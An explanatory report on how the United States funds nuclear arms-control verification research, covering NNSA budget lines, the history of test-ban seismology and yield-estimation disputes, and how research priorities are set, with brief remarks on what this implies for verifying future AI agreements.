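# How the United States funds arms-control verification research, and what that suggests for AI verification

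## What is arms-control verification research, and who in the United States pays for it?

Arms-control verification research develops and tests methods for checking whether states are keeping an agreement to limit weapons. Most of it concerns nuclear weapons. Physicists and engineers work on detectors that can identify plutonium through a container wall, networks that can distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and seals and procedures that let an inspector work inside another country's weapons plant without learning its secrets. The United States has funded this work for more than six decades, often when no treaty in force or in prospect would use the results.

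Most U.S. funding for arms-control verification research now comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads and runs programs against the spread of nuclear weapons. Most of this money goes to the national laboratories, research sites that the department owns and that contractors mostly run, while universities receive a small share. This arrangement is relevant to AI because states that wanted to limit AI by agreement would also need ways to check on each other, and such methods take years to develop.

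### Monitoring, verification and their neighbors

Monitoring means collecting data about what a state is doing. Verification means judging, from those data and other evidence, whether the state is keeping its agreement. People often use the words interchangeably, but different agencies do the two jobs.

Missile counting shows the difference between monitoring and verification. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from 2011 until February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Missiles of this size are comparatively hard to hide. To monitor the limit, the two governments photographed silos and submarine bases by satellite, exchanged lists of what they had and where, and sent inspectors to bases to check samples of the lists. Verification was the job of officials in Washington, who had to decide whether the photographs, lists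 and inspection reports together meant that Russia was within the limit, how many missiles it could have hidden, and whether that many would matter militarily. Officials can also find a state noncompliant without evidence that it has too many missiles. In January 2023 the State Department declared Russia noncompliant because Russia had refused to readmit inspectors after a pause during the pandemic.

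A treaty that limited warheads, including those in storage, would be harder to monitor. A warhead is small, and satellites cannot see it under a roof. An inspector standing beside a closed container cannot tell by looking whether it holds a warhead, a dummy or nothing. The plutonium and uranium in a warhead give off gamma rays and neutrons that a good detector can recognize, but a detailed measurement also reveals facts about the weapon's design that no nuclear-armed state will share. Researchers have therefore tried to build instruments that take the full measurement and display only whether the object passes. Inspectors must be able to trust such an instrument even though the host controls the room and the power supply, and may have had possession of the instrument. No treaty has yet used one to confirm that an object is a warhead.

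Safeguards, a separate activity, are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material, such as reactor fuel, to weapons. Its inspectors audit records, weigh and sample material, and install seals and cameras. *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the part of the Department of Energy's fiscal year (FY) 2027 budget justification that covers most of the work described here, reports that the IAEA verifies peaceful use in 190 countries. An international staff judges whether states comply, whereas under an arms-reduction treaty the rivals judge each other. Most of the inspected states have promised not to own nuclear weapons, so the need to protect a warhead design seldom arises.

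Intelligence agencies use satellites, listening posts and informants to collect data on foreign nuclear programs without anyone's consent, whether or not a treaty exists, and they keep their methods secret. Treaties have made use of some of this collection, and since 1972 agreements between Washington and Moscow have barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. Much of the research that NNSA funds is meant to support monitoring that does not depend on treaties, and the Department of Energy describes its main research program as improving the country's ability to monitor foreign nuclear programs "independently of treaties or agreements."

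Treaty inspectors, IAEA inspectors and intelligence agencies can all use the same detector physics, so a single office can sensibly fund it for all of them. But the finished instruments have different requirements. A host state will want to take a treaty instrument apart before allowing it near a warhead, so the design has to be open to a rival, whereas an intelligence sensor loses much of its value once the target knows what it can detect. Funding the shared physics helps with both, but somebody still has to pay for the extra work of making an instrument acceptable to an adversary.

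### The agencies and who does the research

Two NNSA offices provide most of the funds. The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research and Development (DNN R&D) pays mostly for early-stage research. The Office of Nonproliferation and Arms Control (NPAC) pays for later-stage and applied work. NPAC also has regulatory duties, such as reviewing export licenses for technology that could help a weapons program.

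The Office of Nuclear Verification is the NPAC unit most directly involved with treaties. According to the Department of Energy, NPAC's tasks in this field include monitoring limits on warheads, chemical weapons, and the production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion). NPAC is also supposed to keep the country technically ready to negotiate and carry out future agreements. For this, it develops realistic training objects for experts to practice warhead inspections. In FY2027 it plans to complete a major refurbishment of a warhead-monitoring test facility at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads.

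Neither office has its own laboratories or research staff. They commission work from the national laboratories, chiefly Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge. The first three can say what a detector might register from a foreign warhead mainly because they design and engineer American ones. NNSA's contractors employ about 60,000 people, most of them at eight laboratories, plants and sites, according to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview*. The budget for federal salaries covers only 1,992 full-time staff to oversee them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Most of the contractors' employees work on the weapons stockpile rather than verification, but the verification researchers work in the same institutions and under the same contracts.

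Universities take part mainly through consortia, which are groups of universities under one lead that do basic research with the laboratories and train students who may later work there. DNN R&D supports four such consortia.

Three bodies outside the Department of Energy matter more as users of the research than as funders. A new method is of practical use only if one of them, or the IAEA, adopts it. The State Department negotiates agreements and formally judges, in an annual report to Congress, whether other states are complying with them. It buys little technology itself. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Department of Defense, supplied the American inspectors who went to Russian bases under New START and escorted Russian inspectors at American bases. It also funds some research on inspection equipment. The Air Force Technical Applications Center runs the American sensor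 network that monitors the world for nuclear explosions, and it depends heavily on methods and instruments that the laboratories developed.

### Technology readiness levels

Government offices rate the maturity of a technology by its technology readiness level, or TRL. NASA devised the scale, and other agencies adopted it. It runs from 1, where researchers have observed a basic principle, to 9, where a complete system has worked successfully in real use.

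For example, a new neutron detector for warhead inspections starts at levels 1 to 3, where a physicist notices that a material responds differently to neutrons and gamma rays, works out how a detector could use the difference, and shows by experiment that the idea works. At levels 4 to 6, a team builds the parts, tests them together in a laboratory, and then tries a prototype under realistic conditions. The team needs a test bed for that trial, meaning a facility or instrumented site with the right materials and processes, because a detector that works on a small sealed source may fail next to several kilograms of plutonium behind shielding. At levels 7 and 8, engineers test the prototype in a setting like the one where inspectors would use it, and they finish and qualify the design. At level 9, inspectors have used the detector in real inspections.

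DNN R&D pays for most of the lower and middle part of this range, including the university consortia at the very bottom, and NPAC pays for most of the upper part. This division is an inference from the work each office describes, because the budget justification does not assign readiness levels to either. DNN R&D pays for research, demonstrations and prototypes, which it then develops further or passes to other agencies to adapt to their own needs. NPAC demonstrates and deploys applied technologies. The one large exception is that DNN R&D also builds the nuclear-detonation sensors on American military satellites, which are working equipment at the top of the scale.

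The scale measures whether a device works, but not whether the other side of a treaty will let inspectors use it. Even after an instrument has passed every American test, its developers may have to start again once foreign experts ask to see inside it.

### What the budget contains

Each spring the Department of Energy sends Congress a justification of its budget request for the fiscal year that starts on October 1. The latest, for FY2027, also gives the amounts Congress enacted for the previous two years. The department divides DNN R&D into four lines, shown here in millions of dollars, along with the NPAC line that covers verification.

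| Budget line | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation Detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| Nuclear Detonation Detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
| Forensics R&D | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |
| Total, DNN R&D | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 |
| NPAC, Monitoring and Verification | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |

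DNN R&D accounted for about 3.2% of the $25.4 billion NNSA received in FY2026. NNSA spent 25 times as much on the weapons stockpile as on DNN R&D, and under the FY2027 request it would spend more than 33 times as much.

All of the growth in DNN R&D's budget between FY2025 and the FY2027 request is in one line, the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program. That program would gain $49.5 million while the other three lines together would shrink by about $8 million, for a net increase of $41.2 million. The program maintains hands-on knowledge of uranium enrichment, plutonium chemistry and weapons manufacture at the laboratories. The Department of Energy justifies it on the grounds that the American weapons program and fuel industry have narrowed since the Cold War, leaving fewer people with direct experience of these processes. Its purpose is to preserve expertise, and new monitoring methods are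 at most a by-product. NPAC's Monitoring and Verification line fell by 13% between FY2025 and FY2026, and the FY2027 request would restore little of that.

The same document projects that DNN R&D funding will rise by 2% a year to $886.5 million in FY2031, but such projections do not bind Congress or anyone else.

Congress has not enacted the FY2027 amounts. The defense authorization bills from both chambers' armed services committees would approve the full $2.39 billion that the administration requested for NNSA's nonproliferation account, which includes DNN R&D and NPAC. But only an appropriation provides money, and the bill that the House Appropriations Committee reported in May 2026 would give the account $2.08 billion, 13% below the request, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee said the reductions were meant to make foreign countries less dependent on the United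 States and to refocus NNSA's program for securing nuclear material abroad, reasons that have little bearing on verification research. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the text of its bill until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

In the meantime, a stopgap law extends current spending through December 11, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*. On December 8 the House Appropriations Committee proposed another extension, which would last until March 19, 2027, under the House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). The proposal includes full-year money for only two of the annual spending bills, and the bill that funds NNSA is not one of them, according to the committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). The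 FY2026 column is therefore the best guide for now to what the offices can spend.

Such delays are normal. NNSA operated on year-long stopgap funding in FY2025, and its FY2026 appropriation became law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months late (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). The delays disrupt research less than they otherwise would because the money stays available until NNSA has spent it, so a laboratory project does not lose its funds when the fiscal year ends.

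### Why nobody can say how much goes to arms control

None of the lines in the table corresponds to arms-control verification, and the budget justification offers no way of separating it out.

Within DNN R&D, Proliferation Detection is the budget line closest to arms-control verification research. It includes work on monitoring foreign warheads through assembly, transport, storage and dismantlement, and a treaty on warheads would need ways to monitor each of these stages. But the Department of Energy presents that work as support for "warfighting, intelligence, and nonproliferation missions," and groups it with counterterrorism, the interception of smuggled material and the replacement of radioactive sources in medicine and industry. The rest of the line pays for safeguards, field test beds, the detection of secret weapons programs, and broad technical research, which now includes training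 AI models on data from earlier projects.

Nuclear Detonation Detection raises a different difficulty, because the budget justification gives one sum for research and for building satellite sensors that also have a military use. The research covers the seismic waves and airborne radioactive particles that a secret underground test would produce, and monitoring a ban on nuclear tests is arms-control work by any definition. NNSA builds the sensors to a schedule agreed with the Space Force. They would detect a foreign test, and in a nuclear war they would show commanders where weapons had gone off. Forensics R&D is easier to set aside, since its purpose is to trace the origin of seized material or of a bomb that has exploded.

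NPAC's Monitoring and Verification line has the most misleading label. Along with preparation for warhead inspections, it covers American support for the IAEA, the monitoring of Iran's nuclear program after the recent American military operations there, a uranium enrichment platform for testing safeguards methods, and help with export controls. These activities appear together partly because of how NPAC reports its budget. It still organizes its work in four subprograms, one of them called Nuclear Verification, but it now reports under three headings that cut across them. The FY2027 justification does not give a separate figure for the Nuclear Verification subprogram, which would be the closest thing to an arms-control budget.

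DNN R&D and the Monitoring and Verification line together came to $911.5 million in FY2026, or $873.8 million without forensics. NNSA must have spent much less than that on arms-control verification research, because the total includes satellite sensors, enrichment test beds and support for the IAEA. How much less is guesswork, because whether many projects count depends on whether they are classified by what the researchers were building or by what the government meant to do with it. A detector for foreign warheads, for example, could be counted or left out. These figures also exclude spending by the State Department, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Air Force center, and whatever the intelligence agencies spend in secret.

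The universities' part is easier to estimate. A consortium award is usually about $5 million a year, so four would total about $20 million, or about 2.5% of DNN R&D's FY2026 budget. Three of the consortia are funded from the Proliferation Detection budget line, and their $15 million would be 5% of it. The fourth falls under forensics, and NNSA plans to award it again in FY2027. The 2.5% overstates what universities receive for arms control, since the consortia also work on safeguards and on detecting secret weapons programs.

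## Did money for test-ban monitoring research come before the treaties?

Funding for research on monitoring nuclear tests, the best-known case of verification research, came before the treaties but after negotiations had begun. American and Soviet experts met to discuss a test ban in July 1958, and formal talks opened that October. The United States did not begin large-scale funding of the seismology needed to monitor a ban until September 1959. The first treaty, in 1963, did not cover underground tests, which the seismology was meant to detect. The treaties of 1974 and 1996 could draw on research begun many years earlier.

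### The talks came first

In the 1950s countries tested nuclear weapons mostly in the atmosphere, where others could detect the tests from drifting radioactive debris. On September 19, 1957, the United States carried out a test called Rainier, exploding a 1.7-kiloton device deep enough under Nevada to contain all the debris. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) An outsider could detect Rainier only by its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce seismic waves too.

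Rainier was still the only underground test on record when the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on July 1, 1958. Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that only a few tens of institutions practiced seismology, and that they kept their records on paper and rarely shared them. The delegates accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations.

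The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs. Its author expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more.

The compromise lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests in Nevada, and on January 5, 1959, the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that the new data put the reliable limit closer to 20 kilotons than five. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. This method of evasion became known as decoupling.

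President Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner to look for ways to improve seismic detection. The panel, which reported in March 1959, thought a tenfold weakening of the seismic signal was more likely than Latter's 300-fold figure. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, the panel believed that seismology had received less support than many other sciences and that vigorous research was certain to improve detection.

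Pure seismology in the United States had been receiving about $0.7 million a year. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, roughly 25 times as much, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental underground explosions, both chemical and nuclear. According to Richards and Zavales, the government funded seismology at the level the panel had recommended.

The Defense Department started the program, which was named Vela, on September 2, 1959, according to the National Academies' *Research Support History*. It assigned the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a major expansion of Vela Uniform, the part concerned with underground tests. Bates, in *Vela Uniform*, puts spending on this part at $10 million in the first year and at a rate of $66 million a year after the expansion. Vela's seismology cost $202 million in total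 before 1970, so either that rate did not last or it covered much more than seismology.

Some of the money paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which had about 125 stations, most of them abroad. The stations all recorded in the same format, so seismologists could now compare records from around the world. The network's earthquake data helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. The National Academy of Sciences later wrote that Vela Uniform had "spurred and underwritten" much of the growth of seismology.

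### What the research had changed by 1963

Vela produced useful results within three years. American officials had believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, the level they then equated with a 20-kiloton test. Better records reduced the estimate to about 40. Fewer earthquakes meant fewer suspicious events to inspect, and the United States lowered its demands. It had wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory in 1960 and 1961, but by the end of 1962 it would accept eight to ten.

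Other results made monitoring look harder. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton nuclear explosion about 350 meters deep in a New Mexico salt formation. The signals were stronger than anyone had predicted, but analysts using standard methods placed the explosion 130 kilometers down, where it could only have been an earthquake. They also got the location wrong. Under the inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed, inspectors would have had no right to visit the actual site. Analysts could correct for such errors once they knew the local geology, but they did not know the geology of the Soviet Union.

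In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a seismologist. A compromise on the number might still not have produced a comprehensive ban; Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have consented to one.

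The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification provisions, and each side relied on its own means of observation. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, attribute the omission of underground tests to the disagreement over inspections. Vela's seismology therefore did little to make this treaty possible. But the treaty helped keep Vela going, because one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's four conditions for supporting the treaty was that the United States improve its ability to detect violations.

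The method that solved most of the identification problem came just too late. In 1963 seismologists at Columbia University compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves, which travel along the ground, five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion whose other waves were of similar size. An analyst could therefore measure an event's magnitude from its surface waves and from the waves that pass through the Earth's interior, then check whether the two measurements matched the pattern for earthquakes.

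Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted it to be in 1963. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist had told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s the accepted number was about zero. If the government had begun paying for seismology in 1954 instead of 1959, negotiators might have had the surface-wave method in time to use it, although the political objections would have remained.

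### Budgets did not follow the treaties

Nuclear testing moved underground after 1963, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The United States monitored Soviet tests whether or not a treaty limited them, because it wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing, and every explosion gave seismologists more data. Richards and Zavales credit most of the later progress to this routine monitoring and little to negotiations.

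The National Academies list ARPA's annual spending from 1970 to 1987 on seismic research and on developing instrument arrays. The amounts below are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | ARPA seismic research ($ million) | Test-ban diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | Only the 1963 treaty in force |
| 1974 | 10 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty signed |
| 1976 | 12 | Both sides begin observing the threshold |
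| 1979 | 8 | Talks on a comprehensive ban |
| 1983 | 18 | Washington alleges Soviet violations |
| 1987 | 16 | Talks on new ways to verify the threshold |

Spending fell by about three-quarters during the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that depended on seismology and tried to negotiate another. Part of the early drop was probably due to the end of expensive construction. Spending rose in the 1980s under an administration that opposed further limits on testing but was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the existing limit.

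Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms-control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the American side raised its proposal overnight because the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Fifteen years of research had thus allowed two leaders who needed a summit success to agree quickly and without inspectors, but the limit itself reflected what the United States wanted to keep testing for its weapons program.

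### How a small correction changed a compliance judgement

The new treaty raised a different technical problem. Nobody doubted that stations could detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but analysts now had to measure its size. They estimate the yield Y, in kilotons, from the seismic magnitude m with the formula

m = a + b log₁₀(Y)

and find the constants a and b from explosions whose yields they already know. Solving for Y gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). An error of d in the magnitude therefore multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(d/b).

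The constants vary with the geology. Richards and Zavales cite a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, and a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for a common type of rock at the Nevada site. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, the constants differ because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, old rock under Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. The office put the resulting offset at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. With b at 0.75, an uncorrected offset of 0.35 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9.

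In the 1970s American analysts had no Soviet explosions of reliably known yield to work from. They used a formula based mainly on Nevada and subtracted a correction, which they called the bias. Suppose that the Soviet Union had exploded exactly 150 kilotons, the legal maximum. The Kazakhstan constants give a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada constants would then have arrived at these yields:

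| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 467 |
| 0.20 | 264 |
| 0.35 | 173 |
| 0.40 | 150 |

These examples use published constants because the government kept its own constants secret. Even with a correction of 0.35, the estimate is still a little high because most Nevada tests took place in softer rock than the Soviet tests, which adds to the offset.

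American officials had reason to expect the Nevada formula to overestimate yields elsewhere. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that Defense Department studies had demonstrated the bias by the early 1970s, and that the government refused to accept them. When the United States and the Soviet Union began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the Air Force Technical Applications Center reported Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration later protested in private.

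In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but they recommended one about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine attribute this to caution, since a small correction made the center unlikely to underestimate a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the figure as 0.2, say that the evidence at the time supported at least 0.40, and call the choice "bureaucratic fiat." Evernden had done some of the early studies himself, so he was not a neutral party. But both accounts agree that legal tests near the limit would therefore look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

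Critics of the treaty thought the government's correction was too large. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984, argued that the Carter administration had adopted the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that changing the calculation had made tests of about 300 kilotons legal. Their suspicion was understandable, because the government had changed a secret formula and apparent violations had disappeared as a result.

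Seismologists could check the correction, however, by using surface waves, which don't need it because they largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University used these waves to estimate the yields of the seven largest Soviet tests between 1976 and 1982, and found that all were close to 150 kilotons. People who alleged cheating had claimed 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*.

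The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in 1988. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, and so did about as many American tests when measured the same way. If a country tests right up to a limit, random error will push some estimates over it.

These sources are less independent than they appear, because van der Vink directed the office's study and both Sykes and Richards sat on its advisory panel. The best outside support came from Livermore, which, as a weapons laboratory, had no institutional reason to favor a test ban. Its statistical study also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit, and the head of its treaty verification program told the Senate so in 1987.

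In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, Sykes (1991) later refined the estimates by allowing for differences within the Soviet site. His estimates for five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 were above 150 kilotons, the largest at 170, but he judged all five consistent with compliance. He acknowledged that his method could not reliably detect a violation of 10% or less.

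### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to stop relying on distant seismic stations and proposed an on-site method, CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons, compared with a factor of two for seismology.

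In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The governments kept the results secret, but figures reached the newspapers. For the Soviet explosion, the American and Soviet on-site measurements gave 115 and 122 kilotons, and Sykes found that his seismic formula agreed with them. For the American explosion, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit, though American officials insisted that the test had been legal. A Soviet estimate from distant seismic stations gave 140. The CORRTEX figures were within the method's stated margin of error, but the episode undercut the claim that CORRTEX was clearly better than seismology.

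The experiment also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion that outsiders had measured on site, which they had lacked since 1974. The treaty provided for the two sides to exchange yields and geological data, but only after ratification. The Senate had held back partly because senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, yet the data that might have reassured them was not due until after they consented. The exchange did not take place until June 1988. An exchange in 1974 would not have satisfied everyone, because the treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures, an objection that on-site measurement met.

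In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. That September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new verification rules. The Cold War was also ending, so better measurement was at most part of the reason for these decisions.

### The comprehensive treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest case of research preceding a treaty. When negotiations opened in January 1994, the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, had been developing and testing monitoring concepts for most of two decades. The treaty's verification system later incorporated those concepts. ARPA had also been paying for a prototype of the center that would collect and analyze the data. The prototype grew out of a research center ARPA had supported in the 1980s.

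Seventy-one countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, 1996. It provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the 1958 compromise, but 50 of them are enough to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America.

Signing the test-ban treaty did not bring more money to researchers outside government. The main funding for universities and some contractors was about $12 million a year in 1995 and 1996. According to the National Academies, the Defense Department planned to spend $8.8 million on this in 1997, about 27% less, even though the treaty called for more kinds of monitoring. By then the Department of Energy had become a larger funder than the Defense Department. It budgeted $69.6 million for test-ban research in 1997, nearly two-thirds of it for satellite systems. Its laboratories still run test beds for explosion monitoring.

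In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. That month the Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA* relayed a report that the CIA could not monitor low-level Russian tests well enough to ensure compliance. Monitoring was one of two main objections. The other, which seismology could not have addressed, was that the United States might need to test to keep its own warheads reliable.

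### Which caused which?

The funding began because of negotiations. The Berkner panel met because the Geneva compromise was failing, and Bates writes that Eisenhower expanded the program "to support these negotiations." Before the talks, the United States had spent almost nothing on pure seismology, although it had good reason to expect that other countries would eventually test underground.

The claim that research made treaties possible fits 1974 and 1996 better than 1963. In both later years, negotiators could agree on terms that could not have been verified with confidence in 1963. But better monitoring did not cause either treaty. The 1974 treaty came from the wish for a successful summit, and the end of the Cold War opened the way to the 1996 treaty. Between treaties, the United States kept paying for the research mainly because it wanted to follow Soviet weapons development, not because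 of the prospect of a treaty. That work also improved test-ban monitoring. Verification research with no such second use would have been harder to sustain through the 1970s.

### Did open technical questions cause the delay?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban used technical uncertainty to delay a decision. Their best evidence comes from one of those opponents, Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post when he wrote in 1988 that some officials valued CORRTEX because it was useless for monitoring a complete ban. The more time the two sides spent on it, he wrote, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for such a ban.

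The government also passed up chances to reduce the uncertainty. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, where the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, had already set up three. The White House rejected the proposal while officials criticized seismologists for having no data from Soviet territory.

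Some officials also misused the statistics. A factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be 300, which implied that cheating on that scale would be safe. But the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less is under one in 40, and a government planning to cheat cannot control the direction of the error. Analysts could also have reduced the random error by combining independent methods. Three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, have a combined uncertainty of a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

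However, the opponents pointed to real problems. Decoupling works in principle, and experiments with small chemical explosions in cavities supported the theory in 1960. The Office of Technology Assessment found that nearly all experts thought tests above ten kilotons could be monitored well even if the tester tried to hide them, but they were less confident about smaller explosions. A complete ban covers tests of any size, so some violations will always be too small to detect. Daley observes that opponents emphasized the assumptions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters emphasized how difficult cheating would be, and that neither side's standard of proof followed from the science. He expects the same argument over any limit on the computing power used to train AI.

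Research narrowed the dispute from tests of hundreds of kilotons in the 1980s to explosions so small that distant seismic stations may not detect them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which is skeptical of arms control, quotes a 2022 State Department finding that some Russian activities since 1996 had not met the "zero-yield standard." It also quotes an official admission that the United States does not know how many such experiments, if any, Russia conducted in 2019. More seismology is unlikely to settle that question, and governments would still have to decide whether tests of that size matter.

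## Who decides what verification research gets done?

Program managers at NNSA decide which verification projects to fund, and they choose mostly from ideas that the national laboratories propose. Treaty negotiators, inspectors and others who would use the results can tell NNSA what they need, but most have little research money of their own and cannot require NNSA to act. No single organization is responsible for the whole field.

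### How users make their needs known

The State Department's arms-control bureau issues a verification needs document every year, but the agencies that fund research do not have to act on it. If American negotiators expect a future treaty to limit warheads in storage, for example, the bureau can list the need for a way for inspectors to check how many are in a bunker. In November 2020 the bureau gave its own assessment of the document to the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a review that Congress had ordered. The bureau said that its attempts to influence other agencies' research through the document had been "largely ineffective." Nobody had kept pressing for the listed needs, and each agency had its own priorities.

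The law gives the State Department a larger role than this. The U.S. Code's *Arms control verification* section calls for a comprehensive database of verification research and for "support of relevant research and analysis." Congress wrote it for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became part of the State Department in 1999. But the section does not specify a funding amount for either task.

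The Air Force Technical Applications Center describes its needs in a detailed 20-year technical roadmap. It also holds an annual forum with the funding agencies, the laboratories, universities and companies. The center can say where its existing network falls short, whereas the State Department often has to describe the needs of treaties that nobody has negotiated. But most of the center's budget is for operations, so it can pay for little of the research itself.

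The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's treaty inspectors had no formal way to ask for better equipment. They passed on ideas through colleagues they knew at NNSA.

The IAEA's process is more orderly. It issues one document listing specific near-term projects, which NPAC uses to plan its safeguards projects, and another on long-term research needs, which DNN R&D uses to guide early-stage work. American experts who have worked at the IAEA also come back knowing what its inspectors lack. Because the IAEA has a permanent inspection system, its needs do not depend on whether a treaty is under negotiation.

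### From a need to a funded project

If DNN R&D takes up the negotiators' request, the next step is a document called Goals, Objectives and Requirements. The office prepares one for each of its five subject areas, in consultation with other agencies and the laboratories. Each document covers the next six years and gives general guidance to the managers who choose projects. Methods for checking stored warheads would come under the Nuclear Weapons and Materials Security area.

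These documents were out of date when the National Academies committee examined them. DNN R&D supplied several dated 2013 to 2015 and said that new ones were still in draft, partly because of the pandemic. A six-year outlook from those years would have ended between 2019 and 2021.

The laboratories then submit proposals. A typical project lasts three years, so a difficult instrument will need several rounds of funding. In September 2020 DNN R&D told the committee that it had funded a smaller percentage of proposals on arms-control technology than of proposals on other topics. Laboratory scientists were therefore proposing arms-control work, but the office preferred to fund other research. Its stated priorities that month were satellite sensors for nuclear explosions, the detection of uranium processing and weapons development, and the preservation of skills at the laboratories.

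NNSA's spending followed those priorities. The National Academies list its funding by research area, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Research area | FY2017 | FY2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite sensors for nuclear explosions | 132.3 | 170.3 | +29% |
| Test beds | 61.0 | 91.3 | +50% |
| Detecting weapons development and material production | 58.5 | 70.4 | +20% |
| Nuclear weapons and material security | 43.4 | 34.8 | −20% |
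| Nuclear Verification (NPAC) | 28.8 | 33.2 | +15% |
| All areas, including those not shown | 438.0 | 543.1 | +24% |

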